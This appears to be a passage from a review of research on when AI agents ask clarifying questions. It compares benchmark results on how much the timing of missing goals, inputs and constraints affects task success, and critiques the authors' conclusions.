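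GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those in MCP-Atlas. Each model tried each variant three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of over 6,000 runs. In one condition the agent had complete instructions, and in another it never received the missing information. In the other five, the information arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model usually took with complete instructions. It came as a casual message, such as a request for the result in CSV format, and the agent could not ask for it sooner. MCP-Atlas tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point there came after the first or second action.

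These are the pass@3 results for the two benchmarks where timing made a visible difference. Each pair is one model working on one variant.

| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | MCP-Atlas, constraint | MCP-Atlas, context | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
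| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Number of pairs | 18 | 28 | 23 | 5 | 21 | 24 | 31 |

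On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as giving complete instructions. Supplying it at 30% raised pass@3 by only 0.10 over never supplying it, and supplying it at 70% made no difference. The samples are small, though, and the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 means 9 pairs instead of 14.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that inputs lose value more slowly than goals and stay useful until about halfway. The input scores do fall more gently, but they also started lower. An input added 0.13 when supplied at 10% and 0.03 when supplied at 30%, which is proportionally about as steep as the decline for goals. On SWE-Bench Pro, goals lost value more slowly than inputs. The gain from a goal fell from 0.40 at 10% to 0.25 at 90%, while the gain from an input fell from 0.37 to 0.12. The experiment therefore shows that early answers tend to help more, but it doesn't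 show which kind of answer can best wait.

For missing constraints, only SWE-Bench Pro is informative about timing. An early answer there was as good as complete instructions, and a late one was worse but still better than none. On MCP-Atlas, even complete instructions did not help, so delaying the answer had no benefit to reduce. In TheAgentCompany, agents failed every task with a missing constraint under all seven conditions. Timing had no clear effect on that benchmark's other tasks, most of which agents failed even with complete instructions.

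The paper's abstract states that after the midpoint of a task, any kind of answer does worse than none, but this happened in only a few cases on MCP-Atlas. The clearest was for answers about inputs given 90% of the way through the task, where the result was 0.25 with an answer and 0.33 without. The difference was 0.01 for goals and one pair out of five for context. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints always did better than no answer.

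Under Good's theorem, free information cannot hurt an agent that uses it properly, so any harm from a late answer must come from how the agent handles it. Gulati and colleagues describe agents that learned halfway through a budget report that its figures should be in thousands. Some introduced rounding errors when they rescaled what they had already written.

The same reasoning applies to the decline in general. The tests score only the result, so an agent that had produced the wrong file format could often have started again without penalty. The experiment therefore partly measured how poorly these models go back over their own work. Gulati and colleagues argue instead that the pattern comes mostly from the tasks, because the models' scores rose and fell together across variants. But the scores would do that even if the same tasks were just hard for all the models.

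All four models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Related evidence suggests that newer agents still seldom go back to fix earlier mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last, without telling them whether their work was right. A request that started from code with an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code, and agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. These mistakes were coding errors, not gaps in the instructions, but a wrong guess about an instruction can stay in the code in the same way. Telling agents after each failure that something was wrong, and giving them one chance to fix it, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

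### When agents choose the moment themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks in which agents could ask a simulated user whenever they liked:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

These rates are low, given that the prompt warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to use the question tool. Asking more often was not associated with a higher completion rate. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%.

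Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. For missing goals, they base that time mainly on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark where the value of supplying a goal fell quickly as the task went on. The unscripted sessions used a different benchmark, TheAgentCompany, where supplying a goal early helped no more than supplying it late. The questions came late by the standard of MCP-Atlas, but there is no evidence that this hurt results on TheAgentCompany.

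The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. When Pu and colleagues ran the same three models on TheAgentCompany tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. A language model that reviewed the questions found fault with their timing in at most 4% of the trials with questions, although a reviewer who reads a transcript cannot see what an earlier question would have changed. Pu and colleagues also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user. Over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, it asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. So this model did ask less when questions would burden the user more, at least when the prompt made that explicit.

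The available figures for newer models show how often they ask, but not when in a task they do so. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses. The agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, 15.6% with missing context (which in this test includes inputs) and 4.9% with a missing constraint. One harness had an average rate of 26.6%, while the other three had rates between 8.5% and 10.7%.

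Unlike a missing goal, a missing constraint does not hinder the agent's progress. Agents that were not given the constraint finished 77.5% of their tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but they violated the constraint in every task they finished. An agent that asks only when it meets an obstacle will therefore rarely ask about constraints.

### Asking before there is anything to ask about

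Even if answers lose value with time, an agent that asks all its questions at the start may not yet know what to ask. Elfeki and colleagues tested this on the SQL tasks in HiL-Bench by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the task description and the question tool but no access to the database or its documentation. The model found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore.

The drop was largest for missing and ambiguous requirements. An agent cannot tell, for example, that "overall rating" is ambiguous until it sees that the table has seven rating columns. The drop was smallest for contradictions, probably because the request itself often contains both conflicting statements, so an agent can ask about them immediately. The contrast is probably smaller for ordinary requests, since the researchers designed the blockers to emerge through exploration.

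The two findings fit together because exploring and building affect an answer's value differently. Reading a database schema commits the agent to nothing, while writing a query on a guess does. Suppose an answer is worth 40 until the agent starts to build, the fee is 6, and the agent notices the gap with the probabilities that Elfeki and colleagues measured:

| When the agent asks, if it has noticed the gap | Expected gain |
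|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 0.11 × (40 − 6) = 3.7 |
| After reading, before building | 0.61 × (40 − 6) = 20.7 |
| After building until the answer has lost half its value | 0.61 × (20 − 6) = 8.5 |

The first step that relies on a guess and would be hard to redo is a better trigger for a question than a fixed deadline such as the first 10% of the task. An agent does not know in advance how many actions a task will take, and the point at which work begins to depend on a guess varies. Gulati and colleagues counted actions that agents took before the answer arrived and that did not appear in runs with complete instructions. At the 10% mark, there were no such actions in TheAgentCompany, where agents begin by opening a browser and finding the right page, but they made up 38% of actions on MCP-Atlas, where the first action may already use the wrong tool. Some of those actions were useful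 exploration, so 38% is an upper limit on the waste.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of timing questions, using newer models. Agents built software for 100 jobs based on real commissions from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, with a language model as the client. In one version, the agent inspected the files and asked its questions, then built the software without further contact. In the other, it could ask at any time while building.

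| Model | No questions | Questions at any time | Questions before building | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

The figures are shares of jobs that passed every test. An agent free to ask at any time could have asked everything first, so a good planner should have done at least as well with that freedom as with a separate phase for questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up answers they received while building with their earlier assumptions. In support of this, the agents that could ask at any time were worse at explaining the requirements afterwards. But a separate phase may have led the agents to ask more questions, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

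Even with such a phase, agents stopped asking too soon. Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the time the agent began to build. An agent also cannot expect to learn everything at the start. In the real conversations behind the jobs, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later. An agent therefore needs to be able to ask again once it has started building, and it will have less work to redo if it has left the parts that rest on guesses until last.
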